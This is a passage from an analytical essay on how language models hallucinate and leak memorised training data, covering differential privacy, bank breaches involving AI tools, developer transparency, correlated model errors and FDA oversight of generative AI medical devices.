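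A bank's records contain many near-duplicates. A customer who receives a monthly statement for two years has 24 different statements, all with the same name and account number. A program that deletes identical documents would keep all 24, and the model would be trained on the account number 24 times. To prevent this, the vendor would have to replace the names and account numbers in the statements.

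### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy offers something that filters and the removal of duplicates do not: a mathematical limit on how far any one record can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Training involves chance, so either set could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

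Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The first parameter, ε, limits how many times more likely the record can make any outcome, and the second, δ, is a small extra allowance. Smaller values give stronger protection.

Let S be the set of models that would reveal a particular customer's account number when asked a particular question. Suppose training without the customer's letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model in S. The table gives the highest chance the definition permits when the vendor includes the letter, ignoring δ.

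| ε | e^ε | Highest chance with the letter included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1 in a million |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 3 in a thousand |
| 16 | 8.9 million | No limit |

These are worst cases, and the real risk may be far lower. But a vendor's promise of "differential privacy" means very little unless the vendor states ε.

To meet the definition, the developer changes the training procedure. Each step of ordinary training calculates an adjustment to the model from each example in a batch and applies the average. The private version caps the size of each example's adjustment and adds random noise, which obscures whether any one example was in the batch. Large batches help because they make the noise smaller relative to what the examples have in common. Google used batches of about 518,000 passages for VaultGemma.

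Google applied differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each passage of 1,024 tokens. When Google tested about a million samples of the training data, it found no memorised text, either exact or approximate. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount, although newer ones had memorised less than older ones.

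VaultGemma's privacy protection made it much less accurate. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2 per cent, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8. On the easier set of ARC, a test of school science, the scores were 51.8 and 71.3 per cent. Some of the gap may be due to Gemma 3's newer design and training methods. Google itself compares VaultGemma with ordinary models from about five years earlier.

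The guarantee also weakens when text repeats. VaultGemma's training could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy of a passage as a separate record. By the standard rule, seven copies multiply ε by seven, from 2 to 14. An ε of 14 allows a one-in-a-million chance to rise to a certainty, so the guarantee offers little protection for a passage with seven copies. Carlini and colleagues also considered differential privacy ineffective for heavily repeated text. Developers who rely on it therefore still need to remove duplicates.

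Differential privacy can make hallucination worse. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J 6B, on Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics and used a second model to check each claim. For articles about AI, the share of correct claims was 37.7 per cent without differential privacy, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with the stricter ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently gained nothing from the new articles.

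The difference at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on that test, but it was clearer to human reviewers. Among the articles that had scored better on the automatic check, the reviewers found that the source supported 54 per cent of claims by non-private models and 32 per cent of claims by private ones. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and that they made up false statements in place of what they had failed to learn.

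A vendor can apply differential privacy to fine-tuning alone. According to *VaultGemma*, this leaves the pretraining data unprotected. It might still be enough for a bank, because the bank's own records normally enter the model only during fine-tuning.

### Leaks at financial firms

Community Bank, which operates in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, is the clearest public case of a bank losing customer data through AI. On 5 May 2026 the bank learned that an unauthorised AI application had been used to process customer information. The *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that its parent company, CB Financial Services, filed with the US securities regulator lists names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth among the data disclosed. The incident had not disrupted the bank's operations, but the company considered it serious enough to report because of the volume and sensitivity of the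 data.

An employee uploaded a community bank's data to an unauthorised AI application, according to *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The law firm website WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes the company's report of the breach as the first of its kind to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool. It adds that the bank has not revealed how many customers were affected or named the application.

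*A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) describes a case in which bank staff uploaded confidential data to an AI application. A model trained on the data could have memorised it, but the bank says it reached the application's vendor before any training could happen. WSGR Data Advisor recommends checking that contracts with AI vendors restrict training on customers' data, though a contract cannot protect a bank when an employee uses a tool the bank has never approved.

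Other recent cases look like ordinary breaches. *State Bank of India reports cyberattack* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a leak of thousands of customer records. *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that South Korean authorities are investigating breaches that exposed loan systems and customer data at financial firms. The authorities suspect that AI played a part, but an attacker who uses AI to break into a bank is not exploiting a flaw in the bank's own model.

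Some breaches happen at companies that serve many banks. Vigna (2026), in *IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI*, covers the theft of 153 million driving licences from one such vendor and warns that it is dangerous for an entire industry to rely on a few vendors. Cyber Daily's *US fintech firm OpenAI is using for linking bank accounts to ChatGPT* (2026) reports a cyber incident at Plaid that lasted about two years and was probably another ordinary breach.

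AI companies can also leak confidential data. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the exposure of private chats and business documents at an AI service. If a bank's employees had used the service, their conversations could have been exposed even if no model had been trained on them.

One of these financial cases was a staff upload, and the rest were, or probably were, ordinary breaches. None is known to have begun in a model's training or to have involved an assistant that disclosed its context to the wrong person. On this evidence, premise 1 is right that a model can leak what it learned in training, but that is not how financial firms are known to have lost data.

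Public evidence is thin and skewed towards leaks that people notice and report. Companies often have a legal duty to report a stolen database. But a clerk who finds a stranger's account number in a letter a model has drafted may delete it, and cannot easily tell whether it came from the training data or the bank's own records. Leaks of memorised data could therefore be more common than the public record suggests.

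A bank can investigate this for its own data. It has the letters its vendor used for fine-tuning, so it can test whether the model completes them more readily than similar letters written afterwards, as Cooper and colleagues recommend. It cannot run this test on pretraining data that only the developer holds. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a proper check for memorisation probably requires the training text, because they knew of no other way to find passages that a model outputs only after a long and specific prompt. Premise 4, that only an examination of training can check for such failures, is therefore stronger for memorised data than for hallucination, which an outsider can measure by asking questions and grading the answers.

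## What the two failures have in common

Premise 2 is that the false dose and the leaked letter share a cause, opacity. The word covers several problems, three of which Burrell (2016) distinguished in *How the machine thinks*, in systems such as credit scoring and fraud detection. A company or a state may keep its methods secret. An observer may lack the technical skill to follow them. Or the methods may be hard for anyone to follow, including the developer, because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates.

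These problems need different remedies. If a bank supervisor doesn't know which texts a developer used for training, a law can require the developer to hand over the list. If the supervisor has the list but no one who can search it, the supervisor needs staff and computers. But if the developer cannot explain why its model wrote 50 milligrams instead of 5, a disclosure order will not help, because no one has an explanation to disclose.

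### How much developers disclose

Secrecy is the easiest of the three to measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

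Companies were most secretive about what goes into a model. The table gives the share of indicators that six of them satisfied in four areas.

| Company | How it acquired its data | Size, make-up and availability of the data | Basic facts about the model | Rules on acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 75% | 60% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
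| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 75% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage. These pressures can't be the whole explanation, because IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM is the only company that gives outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data and describes the data well enough for researchers to replicate it.

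The average was 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does not end the secrecy. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but scored only 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

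No company in the index adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, and this gap in disclosure can hide both failures. A hospital that relies on an exam score inflated by memorised questions will underestimate how often the model gets new questions wrong.

The index measures only what companies publish, and a regulator may know more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately. The index also covers the leading models of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

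### Would a fully disclosed model still fail?

If the developer published the weights, code and training data of the hospital's model, the model would still give the child ten times the right dose, because publishing them would not change its parameters. Disclosure could help only if somebody used the information to find the fault and the developer then corrected it.

Models whose developers worked in the open from the start provide a stricter test. Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo models, calls a model fully open only if its training data and code are public as well as its weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) also lists Marin, Apertus and Gaperon as fully open.

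These models still hallucinate. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models, including OLMo-7B, 10,923 prompts in nine areas such as biographies, summaries and scientific references. Software split the answers into separate claims and checked each one against a reliable source. All 14 made many factual errors. GPT-4, one of the best, got between 4 and 86 per cent of its claims wrong, depending on the task.

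Fully open models also memorise training text. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) searched ten million sentences of OLMo-7B's training data and confirmed 634 passages that the model reproduces. Barmina and colleagues tested three open models, the largest of which was OLMo 3 32B, whose training data contains about six trillion tokens. On a 0-to-1 scale of near-verbatim overlap with training documents, it scored 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 when prompted with the start of a training document.

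Fully open models are weaker than the best commercial ones, so these results cannot show how often an equally open frontier model would fail. There is a gap even among small models: on the mathematics tests in *Olmo 3*, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 54.7, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which has open weights only, scored 67.2. But the two failures persist without secrecy, which they should not do if secrecy were the cause.

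Neither failure requires a system that is hard to understand. Publishing OLMo's parameters doesn't make billions of them easy to understand, so simpler systems make a better test. Suppose a short program holds a readable table of birthdays, and its author instructs it to state birthdays for people outside the table as often as real text does, picking those dates at random. Anyone can read the program and see why it invents dates, but it will still invent them. A searchable folder of customer letters is also easy to understand, and it will still show a stranger's letter to anyone with access.

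Equally secretive companies can also produce models that guess at different rates. Google and OpenAI both scored zero in the 2025 index for disclosing basic facts about their models and the size, make-up and availability of their data, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guesses far more often than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is rough because the index scored earlier models, but it suggests that something other than secrecy determines how much a model guesses.

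### How opacity hinders detection and repair

There is a better case for a weaker version of premise 2, in which opacity makes both failures harder to find and correct. Ravichander and colleagues searched large, widely used collections of training text for the origin of some of the false claims. They sorted these claims into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training text, but the model still got it wrong.
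- **Type B:** the training text contained the false claim, or the model took a true one out of context.
- **Type C:** the training text contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that hallucinations do not seem to have a single cause. When models named software packages that do not exist, the false names often appeared in the training text, but when models gave US senators the wrong universities, the training text often contained the correct information.

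Type A and type B errors look the same to a doctor, who sees only a wrong dose. The developer might correct a type B error by cleaning the training data, but a type A error would need a different repair because the data already contains the correct dose. An investigator without the training data cannot tell which repair to ask for.

Secrecy is an even greater obstacle to research on memorisation. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* tested its method of suppressing memorised text on Meta's Llama 2 as well as OLMo. Llama 2's training data is not public, so the paper used a similar public collection instead. The experiment could show that the model reproduced a passage less often after the edit, but could not confirm that the passage had ever been in Llama 2's training data.

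An auditor with full access can still be misled. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 training passages that OLMo-2-1B could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the data and retrained the model. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. So an auditor who finds no exact copy of a leaked letter in a bank's fine-tuning data cannot rule out the model as the source.

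Searching also takes resources that an agency may not have. OLMo 3's training data is free to download, but Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to index it, or about four weeks on a machine with 100 processor cores.

Repair is harder still. *ParaPO* (2025) notes that models spread memorised information across many parameters, which complicates removing a particular passage. A bank can delete a letter from its database, but a vendor that has trained a model on the letter has no single place to delete it from. This problem comes from the model's complexity and would remain even if the vendor published everything.

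Opacity hinders work on both failures in different ways. The hard part of working on hallucination is explaining the errors, while the main obstacle with memorisation is often that the developer keeps the training data secret. An order to disclose the data would therefore help much more with memorisation.

### What researchers see inside a model

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal calculations produce its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how some features strengthened or weakened others.

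The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default, because "can't answer" features became active when a user asked a question. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name suppressed them, and the model answered. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a familiar name, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

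The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model lacked the answer. A medical AI assistant could fail similarly if its training text mentioned a drug thousands of times but rarely gave the dose for a child.

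Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a related mechanism in Google's Gemma 2. Internal signals in the base model distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the same signals affect whether the chat version declines to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have built on something the model had already learned in pretraining.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's artificial neurons were enough to predict when it would hallucinate, and these neurons were already predictive in the base model. Strengthening them also made models more compliant, for example more likely to accept a false premise. This could help explain why medical models both repeat an invented laboratory test from a patient's notes and make up facts of their own.

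Such findings are starting to help with detection. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it writes. With Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had about a 90 per cent chance of ranking an invented name, date or reference as more suspicious than a genuine one. An established method, which compares several answers to the same question, had a 71 per cent chance. The probe needs access to the model's internal activity but not to its training records, which counts against the claim in premise 4 that only examining the training will suffice.

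The mechanism in Claude was misfiring before anyone had identified it, and identifying it did not stop the errors. Anthropic's researchers did gain a way to trigger and study the error, but their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their findings also concern how a model decides whether to answer, and do not show that the same mechanism makes a model reproduce a customer's letter.

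### Rare training data

Perhaps the two failures share a different cause, the way models treat facts and passages that are rare in the training data. The theory of hallucination uses facts that appear once to estimate how many false statements a calibrated model must make, and Feldman proved that an accurate algorithm may have to memorise examples that appear once. Both results depend on the "long tail", the many individually rare items. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes the same difficulty in language models, which must store millions of uncommon facts that training does little to reinforce.

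Experiments with OLMo support the link between rarity and error. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counted how often names and terms occur in OLMo's training data. OLMo recognised a fact more readily when the sentence had a common subject and a rare object than when the two were reversed. A model like this might recognise that aspirin has a certain rare side effect, but less reliably recognise that the side effect can come from aspirin. The difference was small when both terms were common.

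A model may also fail to give a fact because a related one is much more common in its training data. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that frequent knowledge in OLMo's training data tends to displace rarer knowledge in its answers. For example, if medical texts give the adult dose of a drug 1,000 times and the child's dose ten times, the model may still give the adult dose for a child.

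The parallel with memorisation is limited. The theory of hallucination concerns facts missing from the training data, which even a model that had memorised that data perfectly would have to guess. Feldman's result concerns only the labels of examples that did appear in the data, not whole passages.

Repetition also affects the two failures in opposite ways, as the table shows.

| Copies in the training data | Risk that the model gets the fact wrong | Risk that it reproduces the passage word for word |
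|---|---|---|
| None | High, if no rule predicts the fact and the model answers anyway | Very low, unless the text is predictable |
| One | Lower, though the model may not recall the fact | Usually low |
| Many | Usually low, unless a more common fact displaces it | Much higher |

A model is most likely to leak a detail that its training data repeats, such as an account number that appears in 24 monthly statements, and most likely to get a detail wrong, such as a birthday, when its training data doesn't include it. A remedy for one failure can therefore make the other worse, as Ramesh and colleagues found with differential privacy.

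The first of the three readings, that opacity causes both failures, is wrong. The second, that opacity makes them harder to detect and repair, is well supported. The third is partly right. Rare data helps to explain many factual errors and why some memorisation is useful, but not why a model would repeat a customer's letter. This reading also leaves out faulty reasoning, which physicians blamed for most of the medical errors they audited.

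### A common supplier

A hospital and a bank can have the same supplier without their failures having the same cause. If that supplier is a model developer, an inspector might use one visit to examine how post-training rewarded guesses and to search the training data for repeated personal records. These are separate examinations, and the inspector would learn nothing about one problem by examining the other.

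This weakens the case for a single overseer but does not defeat it. One visit is cheaper than two, and a developer might prefer to deal with one agency. But a single overseer would need a separate method for each failure, and it could not assume that a model that rarely hallucinates also protects confidential data.

### When failures coincide

A common supplier can also make failures happen together. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance in any year of relying on an assistant with a serious hidden fault. If every hospital uses a different model and the faults are independent, about one hospital a year will have a faulty assistant, and the other 99 can take its patients. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them have the fault at once.

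Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the tendency of different systems to fail the same people outcome homogenisation. They measure it as a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

If a lender's system and an insurer's each misjudge 5 per cent of applicants, we would expect both to misjudge the same person 0.25 per cent of the time by chance. If the overlap is 1 per cent, that is four times the rate expected by chance. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that systems with the same training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended on how companies adapted it, so two products built on one model will not necessarily fail the same people.

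Buying from different developers may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. They included only questions that both models got wrong, so that accurate models would not look alike merely because both were right.

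| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more. On HELM, the regression predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

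Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because any competent model is more likely to choose a wrong answer that is close to the right one. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The models are also older than those now in use, and a multiple-choice exam differs from a doctor's request for a dose.

They also simulated a job market, using 20 models to rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure how many people the models treated unfairly.

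Uniformity also had some advantages. When each firm could hire only one person, successful applicants did best if all the firms used the same model, because those with offers tended to have several to choose from. The firms did best with the latest models, which were more accurate than a random mixture even though their errors were more alike. A regulator that forced hospitals to use a variety of models might therefore push some hospitals towards worse ones.

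### What this means for regulators

Correlated errors weaken the safeguard of having a second model check the first, which a hospital might adopt without any regulator's help. Suppose both models get the same 1,000 multiple-choice dose questions wrong, and a pharmacist reviews only the questions on which they disagree. If each question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, the pharmacist would miss about 333 wrong answers. At the 60 per cent agreement found on HELM, the pharmacist would miss 600. Regulators that use one model to grade another face the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

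Failures that coincide can also be hard to recognise from inside one industry. Suppose an update makes a popular model more likely to guess. Over the next week, the health regulator receives twelve reports of wrong doses and the banking regulator receives nine of wrong loan terms. Each may blame a careless vendor. If they pooled the reports and knew which products used the model, they would see that all 21 problems began with the same update.

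*Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* (Gaske, 2023) made a similar criticism of legal scholarship, which tended to divide the risks of AI by use, legal question or remedy and so overlooked risks to the whole system. This argument doesn't depend on premise 2, because two unrelated faults in a widely used model can damage several industries at once, whether or not opacity is involved.

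To spot such a pattern, regulators need to know who uses which model, and companies publish little about this. In the index by Wan and colleagues, the average company satisfied 25 per cent of the indicators on how people use its model and 29 per cent of those on its wider impact, which include disclosure of the main products built on it. A register of which hospitals and banks rely on which models would fill much of this gap without requiring anyone to examine how a developer trained its model.

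A register would not reveal errors that models from different developers share. Finding them requires putting the same questions to many models and comparing their wrong answers. Public leaderboards already collect the necessary data, and Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend that the organisations running them continuously track how correlated the models' errors are.

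## What health regulators can reach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate medical software whatever industry its maker belongs to, contrary to premise 3, that a sector regulator's powers stop at its own industry. The FDA's powers depend on the product's purpose, and software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. A frontier developer that sold a diagnostic program would therefore be a device manufacturer. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review. A model that its developer offers for every purpose is normally outside the agency's powers.

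### Intended use and the exemption for decision support

The FDA works out intended use from what a company says about its product and what the product does. Labels, marketing claims and functions that suggest clinical decision-making can each bring software under FDA oversight, as *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains.

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act excludes some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

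1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

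The FDA issued its current guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics accused of adding requirements not in the statute, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Under the new version, the FDA (2026) still treats software that issues one specific directive as failing the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

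The FDA will not regulate a report-drafting language model that summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. If the same tool analyses the scan itself, it is a device. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes a warning that, even in the first use, the model may make a wrong recommendation that the radiologist fails to catch.

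Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in the FDA's approach, while Covington does not consider the revision fundamentally deregulatory. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

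The fourth condition can extend the FDA's reach over opaque models, because a vendor that cannot explain its product may lose the exemption. The FDA recommends that vendors describe in plain language how they developed and validated their software and what data they relied on, even if the software is proprietary. In one of the guidance's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because doctors cannot learn enough about its training data to judge whether the results apply to their patients.

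### Three products built on one model

Suppose three products use the same foundation model. The first is a general chatbot, and a parent asks it how much medicine to give a feverish child. The second drafts discharge notes for hospital doctors. The third reads chest X-rays and suggests a diagnosis.

The exemption does not cover the chatbot's advice, because the parent is not a health professional. The guidance classes software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, such as a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. Yet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots. The developer offers the chatbot for any subject and does not present it as a tool for calculating doses. A parent could get the same wrong figure from a dosing app or a chatbot, but the FDA would have reviewed only the app.

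Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 would follow the FDA's criteria for exempt software when told to. Both models did so in preventive care scenarios, but in emergencies they often gave specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, which would count as a device's output if a company sold software for that purpose. Some of the advice, such as giving aspirin for a suspected heart attack, was suitable for a bystander, but some required a trained clinician. Both models are now old, and the experiment measured the type of advice, not whether it harmed anyone. It does show that a developer's written instructions do not reliably stop a general model from giving device-like medical advice.

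The discharge tool is probably exempt from FDA review. The agency's examples of exempt software include a program that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps to help a professional prepare discharge papers. The tool would lose the exemption if it sent its advice directly to patients, analysed a scan or raised an alarm about sepsis. Occasional errors, such as writing 50 milligrams instead of 5, would not remove the exemption, because it depends on the vendor's intended use, which is still to draft papers for a doctor to check.

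The X-ray reader is a medical device, so its maker must satisfy the FDA before selling it. Makers often do this through the 510(k) route, by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

| Product | Usual status | What the FDA can demand of the product's maker | What the FDA can demand of the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Not regulated as a device unless its maker gives it a medical purpose | No evidence before launch | No evidence before launch, since the developer is usually also the maker |
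| Discharge-note tool for doctors | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | No evidence before launch while the exemption applies | Nothing in practice |
| X-ray reader | Device | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, software records, risk analysis and control of later changes | Nothing in practice, though the developer may volunteer information |

Premise 3 is therefore too simple for health. The FDA can closely examine the riskiest of the three products, including behavior that comes from the underlying model. It cannot examine the chatbot, which may well give medical advice to far more people than the other two products.

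Companies know what the FDA regulates. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In 2024, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom says it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA before launch.

### The model beneath the device

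The FDA twice consulted its digital health advisers about the problem of underlying models. Before the first meeting, in November 2024, DiAngelo (2024) reported in *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA’s legal framework?* that the agency doubted whether its existing framework could accommodate generative AI. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the advisers at that meeting wanted companies' submissions to include a description of the model and how it was developed, estimates of uncertainty, and information about privacy and cybersecurity.

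The second meeting, in November 2025, dealt with digital mental health devices. The FDA observed in its briefing paper that devices may rely on foundation models that "may not themselves be medical devices" and that change rapidly. Experts at the meeting worried about people using unregulated chatbots for mental health support. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health.

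On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposes judging the finished device as the maker intends to deploy it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted by Innolitics). The maker would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results under realistic clinical conditions, for example by running it in a hospital with its output hidden from staff.

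Several of the proposed benchmarks test for failures that, according to the argument against sector regulators, originate in the model. One covers weight-based dosing, another covers false confidence, and a third includes prompt injection. The FDA could therefore discover, without knowing anything about how the developer trained the model, that an assistant gives children ten times the right dose. According to RAPS, the agency concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the extensive testing it has traditionally relied on. For that reason, it proposes to sample a device's competence, somewhat as a medical board does when examining a doctor.

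The paper would also allow a language model to grade the answers if it is as independent as a human grader must be. However, even models from unrelated companies tend to share errors.

The maker may be unable to explain its device's errors. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that device makers may not know how a supplier trains, designs, evaluates and updates its model. The supplier may also control safety-critical behaviour, such as which requests the model refuses. If the X-ray reader misses a rare disease in children, its maker can measure the error and warn doctors, but may not be able to find out whether the training data contained any children's scans.

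The FDA's suggested remedy is a voluntary "master file". The developer would confidentially give the agency details such as where the training data came from, known failures, test results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it, and one file could serve many devices. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the arrangement to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA its recipe but keeping it from the drug company that buys the capsules. The file would not amount to approval of the model, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

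A voluntary file works only if developers have a reason to submit one. The FDA asks what would make the scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The agency has some indirect leverage. It can refuse to authorise a device if the maker's evidence is inadequate, and the maker can then press its model supplier or choose another. This pressure will be weak if medical devices bring in only a small part of the developer's revenue.

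It is unclear how much more the FDA could demand under existing law. The statutory definition of a device includes components, so the agency could argue that its authority covers a model supplied for use in a device. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly leaves open whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal powers. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that the approaches to testing before sale fit existing processes, while those to monitoring afterwards may need new authority.

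None of this is policy yet, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, after patients, providers and companies had filed hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to bear responsibility for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that those who make the tools are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

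### Has the FDA authorised a device that uses a language model?

The closest case is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their blood glucose by voice or text, and the app tells them how to adjust their insulin under a plan set by their own clinician. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 as equivalent to an earlier insulin-dosing program. In June 2026 the company announced that the app used "patient-facing large language models". According to the law firm Steptoe, that would make it the first FDA-cleared medical software to use them.

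The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, however, mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The agency may classify UpDoc by its dosing calculator and disregard the conversation around it. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raises another possibility, that the announcement concerned a different version of the product. Either way, the FDA has not authorised a language model to make the clinical decision, since a fixed algorithm calculates the dose in UpDoc.

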